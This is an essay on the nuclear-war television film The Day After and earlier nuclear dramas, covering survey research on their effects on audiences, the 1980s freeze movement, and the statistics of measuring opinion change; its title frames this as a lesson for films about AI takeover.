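# The Day After and Other Nuclear-War Dramas: What They Did to Their Audiences, and What That Suggests for Films about AI Takeover

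## The Day After, and how a film's effect is measured

*The Day After* is an American television film about a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union and its effects on the people of Lawrence, Kansas, and nearby Kansas City, Missouri. ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983, during a tense period of the Cold War, to an audience that most accounts put at about 100 million. Some of its supporters hoped, and many of its opponents feared, that it would turn the public against nuclear weapons. Several teams of social scientists surveyed people before and after the broadcast to find out whether it did. The film has since become a reference point for people who think a drama can frighten a society into acting on a danger. Since 2023, campaigners worried about artificial intelligence (AI) have asked for a similar film about it.

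### The film

The first part follows ordinary people through a few days of worsening news. Russell Oakes (Jason Robards) is a doctor in Kansas City. The Dahlbergs, who farm southeast of the city, are preparing for a daughter's wedding, and Billy McCoy is an airman at a missile silo. They half hear radio and television reports of a Soviet build-up on the East German border, a blockade of West Berlin and then fighting. Nuclear weapons explode in Europe. People in Lawrence see intercontinental Minuteman missiles rising from the farmland. In a scene that WNYC Studios' *The Day After, Today* replays, a university scientist explains that the missiles take about thirty minutes to reach Russia, and a listener realises that Soviet missiles must take as long to reach them. The region was a plausible target. The Nation's *It's Time to Face Up to Our Nuclear Reality* notes that the Air Force kept 150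 Minutemen around Whiteman Air Force Base, east of Kansas City. The film never makes clear which side used nuclear weapons first.

Kansas City is destroyed, and nothing recovers afterwards. Farmers scoff at the government's advice to scrape off the radioactive topsoil and plant again. Squatters kill Jim Dahlberg on his own land. Oakes, dying of radiation sickness, finds the ruins of his house and weeps while a stranger comforts him. A closing caption warns that a real nuclear war would be much worse.

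Brandon Stoddard, the president of ABC Motion Pictures, had the idea for the film after he saw *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant. Edward Hume wrote the script and Nicholas Meyer directed. According to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of the film's reception, all three presented it as apolitical. They had some grounds for this, since no character takes a position on nuclear weapons. When the Defense Department insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union for the war, the film-makers went ahead without the department's help. Overpeck also reports that they dropped a reference to the Pershing missiles that the United States was about to place in West Germany. However, The Nation describes a scene in which a Soviet official mentions the missiles, so versions of the film may differ.

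Neutrality also suited ABC because the network depended on advertising. ABC cut the project from a four-hour miniseries to a single evening, offered most of the advertising slots in the part before the attack, and kept the sponsors' names secret in case conservative critics put pressure on them. It sold every slot, reportedly for less than its initial asking price of $135,000 per half-minute. David Craig, a television producer and scholar who has written a book on the film, says in GBH's *Forty Years After The Day After* (2023) that the makers also chose neutrality to reach the largest possible audience with an urgent message.

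Overpeck still doubts the claim that the film was neutral. Hume's listed sources were works by supporters of a freeze or disarmament and accounts, two of them from the government, that stressed how destructive a nuclear war would be. Meyer told journalists that ABC was paying to call President Reagan a liar, since officials in Reagan's administration had described nuclear war as survivable. He also told them he meant to "clobber sixty million people over the head". This is good evidence that the film took a side on whether people could survive a nuclear war, but weaker evidence that it took a side on policy, because it proposes no policy.

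Much of the public nevertheless treated the film as a verdict on two policies, the nuclear freeze and deterrence. The freeze was a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification. The movement behind it was also called the freeze, and its groups obtained advance copies of the film and used them to recruit. The proposal was much milder than unilateral disarmament, in which one country gives up its weapons whatever the other does, because it would have bound both sides and left their existing arsenals in place. Deterrence means preventing an attack by keeping the power to retaliate with unacceptable damage. In the version that strategists called mutually assured destruction, each side's retaliatory force has to be so powerful and so hard to destroy that no government would dare to strike first. Defenders of deterrence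 objected to the film because deterrence fails in its story. A person could support both policies, wanting both arsenals to stop growing while still relying on the existing weapons to prevent an attack.

### Counting the audience

Nielsen, the company that measures American television audiences, gave the broadcast a 46 rating and a 62 share. The rating means that 46% of all US homes tuned in, according to KION, and the share means that 62% of the televisions in use that night were tuned to it, according to Mental Floss. Dividing the rating by the share suggests that about three-quarters of homes had a television on.

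Neither figure is a count of people. A 46 rating came to nearly 39 million households, so the usual total of 100 million assumes a little more than two and a half viewers in each. *Before and After The Day After*, by one of the research teams (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), gives "over 80 million", or about two per household. The totals may differ because of the number of viewers assumed per household, or because of how much of the film a person had to see to be counted. The audience was enormous by either estimate. Among entertainment programmes, only the last episode of the comedy *M\*A\*S\*H*, earlier the same year, had drawn more.

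Ratings show how many people a film could have affected. Psych Web's *Media Effects*, a psychology text, separates reach from effect by using "media effects" only for measurable changes in what individuals think or do.

### What a film might change

A film can change how much an issue is on people's minds, which researchers call salience, whatever people think about the issue. Miller and Quarles (1984), in *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, measured salience by asking adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, to compare their concern about nuclear war with their concern about inflation, unemployment, crime and American military involvement abroad. A film can also change people's estimates of how likely a war is, how bad it would be and whether they would live through it.

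Feelings are separate from estimates, and there is more than one kind. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) uses a distinction that Diamond and Bachman drew in 1986 from surveys of American high-school seniors. Nuclear concern is frequent worry about nuclear war, while nuclear despair is the belief that annihilation is likely and that humanity will probably not survive. Diamond and Bachman found the two uncorrelated, and only the concerned students were more inclined than others to take part in politics. Asking people only whether they are "afraid" could mix up the two.

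A sense of efficacy is the belief that one's own actions can help prevent the danger. Intentions are what people say they will do, and behaviour is what they later do. A policy attitude is support for or opposition to a particular measure, such as the freeze or higher defence spending. An elite effect is a film's influence on officials and leaders, which may occur even if the mass audience does not change.

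These can move separately. Imagine a viewer, Ruth, a bookkeeper in Des Moines, who answers the same questionnaire twice.

| Possible effect | Ruth two weeks before the film | Ruth ten days after it |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Names unemployment as her main worry | Names nuclear war |
| Estimate of danger | Thinks her family would somehow survive a war | Thinks they would die |
| Feelings | Uneasy when the subject comes up | Sad, and sleeping badly |
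| Sense of efficacy | Thinks a letter to her senator might count for something | Doubts it |
| Intention | Has no plans | Says she will go to a freeze meeting |
| Behaviour | Has done nothing | Has not gone to a meeting |
| Policy attitude | For a freeze on both sides, against unilateral disarmament | The same |

A pollster who asked Ruth only about arms policy would record no effect at all. Nor is she being inconsistent. Suppose that she judges policies by the expected loss from war, which is the probability of war under each policy multiplied by the harm that a war would do. She prefers a freeze to an arms build-up if

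*p*(freeze) × *H* < *p*(build-up) × *H*

and the harm, *H*, cancels. The film has raised *H*. It has told her nothing about the two probabilities, which depend on what Soviet leaders want and on what restrains them. A greater harm matters to the choice only if she sets some other cost against the risk of war, for instance the fear that a weaker United States would have to give way to Soviet demands. Even then its direction depends on which policy she already thinks safer. A neighbour who believes that missiles prevent war could watch the same film and come away wanting more of them.

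Real viewers showed a similar pattern. For *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, Nelson and Slem (1984) gave 370 university students a questionnaire eight days before the film and again ten days after it. The students' attitudes to arms control correlated with their opinions about Soviet intentions, the value of nuclear superiority, and the effects of nuclear weapons. After the film, viewers were more anxious and more convinced of the harm nuclear weapons do, but their attitude to arms control had not changed significantly. Nelson and Slem's explanation was that the film affected only one part of this set of related beliefs. That explanation does not depend on the sample being young university students.

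Communication researchers had reason to expect a modest effect. According to the review that opens *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, American studies from the 1940s on repeatedly found that propaganda reinforced people's preferences and seldom changed them.

### How researchers look for a change, and what they can miss

The cleanest test of *The Day After* would have been to pick half the country at random to watch it and keep the other half from watching. Nobody could do that, so most of the research on the film consists of quasi-experiments, which compare exposed and unexposed people without assigning them at random.

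In a panel survey, researchers question the same people before and after an event. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed a household sample two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. With a panel, researchers can see who changed and in which direction, even when opposite changes cancel in the total. But some people drop out between rounds, and the first interview can itself set people thinking about nuclear war. Nelson and Slem tried to limit the second problem by not telling the students the study's purpose, and by asking whether they had seen the film only after the second questionnaire.

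A repeated cross-section avoids both problems by questioning a different random sample each time. *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reports such a survey by the same team that counted 80 million viewers. Interviewers telephoned 510 people across the country on the evening of the broadcast, before the film began, and 418 others after it ended. Only hours separated the two rounds, so little else in the news could have caused a difference. But with samples of this size, chance alone can easily produce a six-point gap on a question that divides the public evenly, so a smaller real shift would be hard to detect. The later answers may also reflect more than the film. ABC followed it immediately with a live discussion that opened with Secretary of State George Shultz defending the administration's policy, and some of the 418 may have heard him before they were interviewed.

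Many studies compare viewers with non-viewers, but people who already care about nuclear war are more likely to choose a film about it. Miller and Quarles interviewed 92 people before the broadcast and 232 after it, and asked whether they intended to watch. They concluded that viewers were more likely to discuss nuclear issues because of this self-selection. A researcher who had only the later interviews could easily have attributed the discussions to the film.

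Publicity causes the opposite error. *The Day After* was a media event, made up of the broadcast and all the publicity, controversy and discussion around it, and people who skipped the film could hardly avoid the rest. The National Education Association issued its first "parent advisory". Education Week (1983) reported that ABC was distributing an eight-page viewers' guide and that a teachers' group was supplying questions for classroom discussion, which would reach pupils whether or not they had watched. By Overpeck's account, members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group opposed to nuclear weapons, appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast.

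Suppose that 30% of viewers and 30% of non-viewers named nuclear war as a top worry in early November, and that by December the figures had risen to 50% and 45%. Subtracting the non-viewers' rise from the viewers' gives the film itself an effect of five points. If publicity caused the non-viewers' rise, however, the film and its publicity together moved viewers by twenty points. Both answers are correct, and a campaigner would probably care more about the second. Studies of the 1983 broadcast faced this problem. Schofield and Pavelchak found many of their effects in the whole sample, not just among viewers. *When Imagination Defies Television* (Steyaert, 1985) reports tests of 63 undergraduates before and after the film, and questionnaires from another 316 students who had not seen it. Steyaert also found movement among non-viewers and suspected that the surrounding programmes and discussion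 had caused it, but samples like these can't confirm that.

Laboratory experiments avoid self-selection by randomly assigning volunteers to watch the film or something else. Any later difference between the groups beyond chance must come from what they watched. But participants have not spent a fortnight reading warnings about the film, and they do not talk it over with their neighbours the next morning. An experiment can therefore isolate the effect of the film but underestimate the effect of the broadcast, which includes the publicity and conversation around it.

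The wording of the questions also limits how much change a survey can detect. Polls in 1982 had found as many as eight in ten Americans in favour of a freeze. If a film won over one in five of the rest, support would rise from 80% to 84%, which is within the sampling error of the survey that Adams reports. A yes-or-no question also misses people who already supported a freeze but felt more strongly about it after the film.

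A survey's timing also limits what it can measure. People telephoned late on a Sunday night can report a feeling or an opinion, but they have had no chance to join a group or change a vote, and a strong feeling may fade within weeks. Crossen and colleagues also checked behaviour by examining communications to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. These records don't depend on what people say about themselves, but they are better for detecting a burst of calls than a slow change of habit. There is no survey of officials. The evidence about Reagan, who saw the film before the public did, comes from his diary, his memoirs and people around him, and there is no comparison case to show what he would have thought without seeing it.

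Every before-and-after comparison assumes that opinion would not have changed without the film. Powell's survey data suggest that expectations of imminent nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling by the time of the broadcast. If worry was declining by two points a month and the film raised it by two, surveys a month apart would show no change. Only a series of polls that began well before November 1983 could detect the film's effect.

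## Nuclear alarm, earlier films and the freeze movement up to November 1983

A generation before *The Day After*, Americans lived through a long wave of nuclear fear, accompanied by frightening films. That fear then collapsed within about two years, which gave people in 1983 reason to doubt that the new fear would last long enough to change policy.

### The fallout scare, *On the Beach* and the test ban

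Weapons tests caused much of the alarm of the 1950s. In 1954 American hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and made Japanese fishermen ill 85 miles from the test site. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago the next year, and by 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, was appearing in wheat and milk. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how the government added to the fear with air-raid drills and evacuation plans. During the Berlin crisis of 1961 President Kennedy urged people to prepare for an attack, and the administration answered many panicky requests by distributing 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet. The Cuban missile crisis followed in October 1962.

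A movement against nuclear testing grew alongside the fear. Its main organisation, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), relied on famous sponsors and newspaper advertisements, one of which showed the paediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning over a little girl. By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue the temporary halt in testing then in force. Boyer thinks the campaign strengthened opposition to tests, but reports that this opposition weakened whenever tension with the Soviet Union rose and grew when it eased. Greater fear did not always help the campaigners, since some people responded to it by wanting better weapons.

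*On the Beach*, Stanley Kramer's 1959 film of Nevil Shute's best-selling novel, takes place in Australia after a nuclear war has killed everyone further north. The characters wait for the radioactivity to reach them, and many choose suicide. President Eisenhower's cabinet discussed the film that December. Leo Hoegh, the director of civil defence, complained that it produced "a feeling of utter hopelessness" and so undermined his efforts to get people to prepare. Analysts at the State Department and the United States Information Agency feared instead that it might move audiences to demand a ban on nuclear weapons, when the government wanted slower disarmament with safeguards. Critics of *The Day After* would make the same two complaints. The officials in 1959 were guessing, so their complaints are poor evidence of how the film affected audiences. That year, 64% of Americans named war, especially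 nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. The film opened only in December, so it probably drew on a fear that already existed.

The test ban eased this alarm. On 24 September 1963 the Senate ratified a treaty that ended tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but still allowed them underground. The share of Americans who named war as the most urgent problem had fallen to 16% by 1965, and the issue soon dropped off the list. The Student Peace Union's conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, but only twenty-five came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. Two of the best-known nuclear films, *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail-Safe*, came out in 1964 and drew large audiences. They may have slowed the decline, but they did not stop it.

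### *The War Game*

The British film-maker Peter Watkins made a much harsher film during this lull. *The War Game*, a 47-minute BBC drama in the style of a news magazine, shows a Soviet warhead overshooting its target and exploding near Canterbury. Police shoot the worst of the wounded, and firing squads later execute people for taking part in disturbances. Watkins cut interviews into the story in which passers-by know very little about nuclear war.

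The BBC withdrew the film before its provisional screening date of 6 October 1965, calling it "too horrifying for the medium of broadcasting". People in government had also disliked it, and writers on the case disagree about how much they influenced the decision. The BBC allowed screenings to invited audiences, and the National Film Theatre in London showed the film in April 1966. It won the Academy Award for best documentary feature in 1967, but British television did not show it until July 1985. Until then it reached people who went looking for it, such as the 250 or so who watched it at a peace rally in Philadelphia in 1968. Most of them probably already agreed with Watkins, so their reactions could not show how a national audience would have responded.

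### Why attention faded

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton offered the best-known explanation. After interviewing survivors of Hiroshima, he concluded that they managed to carry on by shutting off feeling, which he called psychic numbing. From the 1960s he applied the idea to people who faced only the prospect of nuclear war. He argued that people come to terms with their own death partly by expecting something to outlast them, such as their children, their work or nature. A nuclear war could end all of these, and because people cannot face that, they deaden their feelings about it and carry on as usual. Some evidence suggests that people were still afraid. When a power failure blacked out the north-eastern United States in November 1965, many people assumed that a nuclear war had begun.

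Boyer objects that a tendency people always have can't explain why they marched in 1960 and stayed at home in 1970. He raises the same objection to blaming the Pentagon and its contractors, whose economic interest in nuclear weapons had been large since the early 1950s. He proposes five causes that did change around 1963.

One was that the danger seemed to have shrunk. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed the test ban in 1968, and the SALT I agreements of 1972 limited missile defences and, for five years, missile launchers. The treaties did not stop the arms race. The United States carried out more tests in the five years after the ban than in the five years before it, and new missiles could carry up to sixteen separately targeted warheads. But fear depends on how likely people think the weapons are to be used, as well as on how many there are. Boyer concedes that some of the relief was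 reasonable, since relations between the superpowers were improving.

Nuclear weapons also became harder to picture. Underground tests produced no mushroom clouds to televise and much less fallout for parents to worry about. Civil defence shrank. Strategists wrote in acronyms, and missiles had names like Poseidon and Hound Dog. Novels, films and television programmes about nuclear war became rare, which made the danger seem even more remote. The government was also promoting nuclear power as a source of cheap electricity and medical advances, and the country had thirty-seven nuclear plants by 1973. In Boyer's view, these hopes offset the fear of the bomb, as if supporting peaceful uses of nuclear energy made the weapons less dangerous.

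Nuclear strategy had become the work of a small group of specialists whose game theory and computer simulations few citizens could follow. The theory of deterrence did reach the public, especially after Defense Secretary Robert McNamara began to promote it in the later 1960s. It reassured people by giving them a reason to think that large arsenals made war less likely.

The fifth cause was the war in Vietnam, together with the New Left, the student radical movement of the 1960s. In a 1969 Gallup poll, 63% of people listed Vietnam among the country's most important problems, and 2% listed the danger of nuclear war. When SANE's board met in July 1966, nuclear disarmament was item nine on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam. Student radicals dropped the subject partly because they found SANE stuffy and undemocratic, and partly because residents of the poor neighbourhoods where they went to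 organise cared more about garbage collection. They also assumed that the technocrats running the country were rational enough to avoid a nuclear war.

Boyer does not estimate how much each cause contributed, but his dates allow a rough sorting. Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was already describing a changed public mood in January 1964. The major escalation in Vietnam came in February 1965, and the publicity for deterrence and nuclear power was mostly later still, so these probably prolonged the apathy but can hardly have started it. The loss of visible reminders and the relief that followed the test ban fit its beginning much better. A film can supply a visible reminder, but it has much less power over the other four causes.

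### What a Hiroshima film did to its viewers

Two University of Missouri sociologists, Donald Granberg and Norman Faye, tested the effect of such a reminder. In 1970 they showed students a documentary about the two atomic bombings, and in 1972 they published the results as a study of making the abstract concrete. The film was almost certainly Erik Barnouw's *Hiroshima-Nagasaki, August 1945*. Japanese cameramen shot most of its footage in the two cities shortly after the attacks. According to a note on the documentary by the Dutch broadcaster VPRO, the footage stayed out of circulation for twenty-five years because it was so unsparing. Americans had seen a little of this material before. Gaulkin (2019) describes a 1946 War Department film that used footage confiscated from Akira Iwasaki, one of the Japanese film-makers, credited it to army cameramen, and focused on twisted steel and stone.

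Later accounts of the results differ. Boyer writes that the students were more resistant to the idea of nuclear war after the film. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reports that they were more anxious and less inclined to want to survive such a war, but that their preferences on nuclear policy had not changed. Both accounts could be right if the students came to dread nuclear war more without changing their minds about how to prevent it. That would make the study an early example of the pattern Nelson and Slem later found among students who watched *The Day After*. The students were tested immediately after the screening, and Boyer doubted that the effect would last. He compared them to drivers who slow down after passing a bad accident and speed up again as the memory fades.

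### What people believed before the broadcast

By the early 1980s, social scientists had surveyed Americans about nuclear war many times. The psychologist Fiske reviewed more than fifty studies going back to 1945. On average, people in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and people in a Chicago survey put it at one in two. In 1983, about 70% of Americans rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s, when most people thought the armed forces could at least prevent heavy damage.

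People interviewed by telephone pictured nuclear war in bleak but vague terms. They described ruin, blinding light and barren land, and gave about twice as many general impressions as specific ones. They said more about wrecked buildings than about injured people, whereas survivors of Hiroshima talk almost entirely about human suffering. So *The Day After* had something to add, even for viewers who already expected a nuclear war to destroy everything.

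Most people seldom worried about nuclear war. Fiske finds this puzzling, and compares the average American to a friend of hers who has a one-in-three chance of dying from cancer and carries on as normal. The comparison probably makes people look stranger than they were, because a cancer diagnosis usually concentrates the danger in a much shorter time. For someone who expects to live another forty years and thinks the risk is the same each year, a one-in-three lifetime chance of war is about 1% a year, or roughly 10% over the next decade. That fits the finding that the average person thought a nuclear war fairly unlikely within ten years. Still, 10% is a large chance of losing everything, and some of the calm may have been the numbing Lifton described. A short survey can't easily distinguish a numbed person from one who isn't worried.

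Most people had never written to a politician about nuclear weapons, signed a petition or given money to a group. Fiske points out that most Americans do little beyond voting on any issue, and that nothing suggested people expected their actions to make a difference. The few who campaigned against nuclear weapons differed from everyone else mainly in thinking about nuclear war often, for several minutes a day, and in believing strongly that citizens could help prevent it. They did not think that anyone could survive it. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought that nobody could prevent the war but that they might live through it.

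Fiske concludes that beliefs about nuclear war had changed remarkably little in forty years. This can be reconciled with Boyer's account of alarm and apathy, because they are mostly describing different things. People went on thinking that a nuclear war would be terrible and might happen, but how much it was on their minds rose and fell steeply, as did the amount of campaigning.

### The rise of the freeze

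Several of the conditions behind the apathy had weakened by 1981. American troops had left Vietnam, and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant had damaged the reputation of civilian nuclear power. The Senate had not ratified SALT II, the next arms treaty. President Reagan was increasing military spending, and his officials had made deterrence less reassuring by discussing how the country might survive a nuclear war. Thomas K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defence, recommended digging a ditch and covering it with doors and dirt, and said, "If there are enough shovels to go around, everyone is going to make it."

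The defence researcher Randall Forsberg had already given the opposition a demand in her 1980 "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which proposed a freeze by both superpowers. People could understand the proposal without knowing the strategists' vocabulary. In November 1980, on the day Reagan won the presidency, voters in three state senate districts of western Massachusetts approved a freeze. Randy Kehler, who had helped to organise that vote, became the campaign's national director. Overpeck lists the Catholic bishops, the United Presbyterians and the American Baptists among the religious bodies that endorsed a freeze in 1981.

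The movement was at its most visible in 1982. On 12 June a crowd marched through New York to Central Park. Overpeck puts the crowd at hundreds of thousands, and Powell at more than a million. That autumn ten states voted on the freeze, and all but Arizona approved it. Some accounts say eight out of nine states approved it because they leave out Wisconsin, which voted in September, before the others voted in November. The votes were advisory, since no state could freeze the country's nuclear arsenal.

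The freeze campaign had less success in Congress. On 5 August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202, in favour of a version that suited the administration. After the midterm elections brought in more Democrats, the House passed a freeze resolution on 4 May 1983 by 278 to 149, but only after weakening it with amendments, including one that would end a freeze if weapons reductions did not follow. Later that month the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile. On 31 October 1983, less than three weeks before the broadcast, the Senate set the freeze aside by 58 votes to 40. The film therefore came too late to help the campaign in the main congressional votes, but at a time when it badly needed new energy.

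Public support for a freeze seemed overwhelming, at up to eight in ten in the polls of 1982 and 77% in Fiske's review, and it varied little by sex, age or income. But according to Overpeck, about as many people doubted that the Soviet Union would honour the agreement. If both figures were exactly 80%, at least 60% of the public held both views. These people may have been endorsing a freeze on the understanding that inspectors could verify it, or simply saying that they wanted the arms race to stop. Either way, their support depended on a condition that many of them did not expect the Soviets to meet.

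This made the freeze easy to attack. Opponents only had to persuade people that Moscow would cheat, not that more nuclear weapons were desirable. In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" that could not be trusted to keep such agreements. On 1 September the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into its airspace, killing everyone on board, which convinced many people that Moscow could not be trusted.

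### Had the fear already peaked?

In a late-1981 poll cited by Overpeck, three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. That is hard to reconcile with the surveys in which people put the chance at one in three over a whole lifetime. Part of the difference may come from what the poll asked. Someone who thinks a war is only slightly more likely than not can say they expect one, so the result doesn't mean that the average person put the probability at 75%. A single poll from a tense winter is also weaker evidence than several surveys that agree.

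Powell finds that expectations of an imminent war peaked in 1982 and then declined. The freeze movement's largest march and its referendum victories also came in 1982, which fits this pattern. The decline is odd because relations with the Soviet Union got worse in 1983. Besides the speech and the airliner, Reagan announced a missile defence programme, and the United States prepared to put new missiles in West Germany. Powell suggests that unemployment and the economy competed for people's attention, and raises the possibility that the public had reached a saturation point. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, but either way freeze groups were trying to revive a concern that had probably begun to fade.

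On 30 October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan described "nuclear winter" in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement with a claimed readership of 80 million. He and his colleagues had calculated that dust and smoke from a nuclear war would darken the sky and lower surface temperatures to −25°C, killing crops and farm animals. A box beside the article suggested that readers write to Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Powell remarks on the mismatch between a threat to the human species and the suggestion of writing a letter.

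### What people expected the film to do

Freeze groups began preparing for the film in late summer. In the campaign's files, Overpeck found organisers who saw a chance to reach tens of millions of people who had never taken an interest in the issue. "ABC is doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue," said Janet Michaud of the Committee against Nuclear War. The groups planned viewing parties, candlelight vigils and town meetings, and sent local activists kits with discussion questions. Powell reports that Ground Zero, an anti-nuclear education group, handed out 200,000 viewing guides. One of its leaders proposed using the American flag at events so that people would stop thinking of peace work as unpatriotic. SANE and the freeze campaign wanted viewers to be able to call local organisers as well as a national number. Another group planned to advertise the number 800-NUCLEAR during the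 film, but ABC refused to run the advertisement that night or for forty-eight hours afterwards.

Much of this planning followed from the sensible theory that frightened people stay passive because they see no way to help. If so, somebody had to offer them a way within hours of the scare. One new group, the Day Before, borrowed Lifton's language and promised community forums that would release the power trapped behind people's "psychic numbing and despair".

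Conservatives also expected the film to sway viewers. William Rusher, the publisher of *National Review*, predicted "ignorant public hysteria" when the country needed calm. Congressman Henry Hyde of Illinois said television conveys emotion better than argument and would give viewers only the fear. The evangelical preacher Jerry Falwell called the film a pre-emptive strike against deterrence and demanded equal time on ABC.

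The White House was concerned enough about *The Day After* to plan a response. Powell, relying on the historian William Knoblauch, describes a memorandum of 9 November in which Robert Sims of the National Security Council set out the plan. His staff would write talking points for officials and friendly columnists, a digest for the press, and answers for the commanders of military bases. Defense Department officials would be available to radio and television talk shows. The plan aimed to leave viewers with renewed support for Reagan's policy. In public, David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained that the film would leave many people with "a sense of hopelessness" and did not address how to prevent a war. Hoegh had made almost the same complaint about *On the Beach* in 1959.

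The opponents feared both hysteria and hopelessness, but hysterical citizens might have demanded a freeze, while hopeless ones would probably have stayed at home. Diamond and Bachman's later survey work on high-school seniors partly supports this, since the students who despaired took less interest in politics. The freeze groups therefore had as much reason as the White House to worry about despair.

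Mental health professionals worried about harm to viewers, whatever their politics. Some psychiatrists advised against watching alone. A group of education specialists wanted to keep children under twelve from seeing the film and to have adults closely supervise those aged twelve to fifteen. Others disagreed. A University of Wisconsin professor told *Newsweek* that children should be aware of nuclear war and able to ask questions about it. ABC set up a telephone line for distressed viewers. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility cleared their schedules for Monday, 21 November, because they expected a rush of patients.

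## Opinion on arms policy, and what people did, after the broadcast

Seventeen days before the broadcast, Kevin Hopkins, the director of the White House Office of Policy Information, sent a memorandum to Edwin Meese, one of Reagan's closest advisers. Hopkins had just attended a screening of the film and thought it could have "a significant effect on public opinion". He wanted Reagan to give a five-minute speech on national television immediately before it, and he enclosed a draft. Both documents are in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *The Day After* (2022), a digitised folder from Meese's files. Hopkins and the freeze groups both assumed that seeing the horror of a nuclear war would change people's minds about arms policy unless someone influenced them beforehand, but the surveys give that assumption little support.

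### The survey on the night

William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University conducted 510 telephone interviews before the film and 418 after it. They asked about defence spending, a nuclear freeze, nuclear disarmament, how likely a nuclear war was, how severe it would be, and whether people felt able to influence matters of war and peace. They also asked whether a nuclear war was more likely under Reagan or under Walter Mondale, the former vice-president who hoped to run against him in 1984.

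The two groups gave much the same answers on arms policy. The shares in favour of a freeze by both superpowers and against unilateral disarmament did not change. After the film, people thought nuclear war no more likely or severe than before. The result on severity is surprising, since the film is mainly about how terrible a nuclear war would be. But most Americans already thought they would not survive one, so their answers could not become much bleaker.

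People who answer a pollster late on a Sunday night may differ from those who answer in the early evening, and such differences could have hidden a change in opinion. The team adjusted for age, education, sex and party, and still found no marked shift.

### What "no change" can mean

Two random samples will differ a little even if nobody has changed their mind. The standard error of a difference is a measure of how large these accidental gaps usually are. For shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ in samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, it is

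√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

Researchers usually treat a gap as real only if it is at least about twice its standard error, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

If 80% of people supported a freeze, as some polls suggested, the standard error of the difference between samples of 510 and 418 would be √(0.8 × 0.2/510 + 0.8 × 0.2/418), or about 2.6 points. The team could not have distinguished a measured rise of less than about five points from chance. They would have missed a real rise of five points about half the time, since the samples would have shown a smaller rise as often as a larger one. Support would have had to rise to about 87% for the team to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the change.

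The survey could therefore easily have missed a real rise of four points. Four percent of the film's 80 million viewers would be more than three million people, several times the size of the largest freeze march. The survey is good evidence that the film did not cause the overnight mass conversion that Hopkins feared and many campaigners hoped for, but it cannot rule out smaller shifts in opinion.

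Also, the 510 people interviewed before the film had already been exposed to weeks of publicity, so even with a larger sample, the comparison could measure only the effect the broadcast added to that of the publicity.

Opinion might also need more than an hour or two to change. The students Nelson and Slem questioned had ten days, but their attitude to arms control did not change significantly either.

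### The eleven points that moved

One answer did change. Before the film, nearly 47% of people would not say that either Reagan or Mondale was more likely to preside over a nuclear war. Afterwards 58% would not. The standard error here is

√(0.47 × 0.53/510 + 0.58 × 0.42/418) ≈ 0.033

or 3.3 points, so the gap of 11 points is more than three times as large. Chance alone would produce a gap this big less than once in a thousand such comparisons. Because the team asked about seven topics, it had seven opportunities to find a fluke, but even then the odds are below one in a hundred. The real change was probably somewhere between 5 and 17 points. Telephone samples vary a little more than the formula allows, but the result has room to spare.

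In a later article on the survey, Crossen and colleagues, including Adams, called this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, political scientists' term for the rise in support a president often gets during a national crisis. They argued that the film helped Reagan because fewer people linked him with nuclear war after seeing it. A rally behind Reagan might also have raised support for his policies, but respondents' views on defence spending did not change. This doesn't rule out a rally, since people can rally behind a leader without supporting his programme.

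There is also a more mundane explanation. Reagan was in office and had a reputation for belligerence, so more people probably named him than Mondale before the film. Suppose that 35% had named Reagan and 18% Mondale, and that afterwards about a fifth of each group decided they could not say. Only the 47% and 58% in this table are the team's figures, and the rest are invented.

| More likely to preside over a nuclear war | Before the film | After the film |
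|---|---|---|
| Reagan | 35% | 28% |
| Mondale | 18% | 14% |
| Would not name either | 47% | 58% |

Reagan gains seven points and Mondale four, although nobody likes Reagan any better. People have become less willing to blame a nuclear war on one politician. The film could well have that effect, since its crisis begins in Berlin and viewers never learn for certain which side used nuclear weapons first.

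The administration's efforts may have contributed too, since some of the 418 may have heard Shultz before the interviewers reached them. The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* reports that the White House and ABC had worked together on that discussion, and that Shultz's task was to argue that Reagan's deterrence policy also aimed to reduce nuclear weapons. Underwood (2011), in *The Apocalypse will be Televised*, adds that the White House was ready to use aggressive red-baiting.

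A retreat to neutrality is the simplest explanation, because the neutral answer gained. A rally and Shultz's influence are also possible, and the survey can't separate them. Whichever explanation is right, the film did not turn people against Reagan that night, which was the danger Hopkins had wanted a presidential address to prevent.

### Did nuclear war matter more to people?

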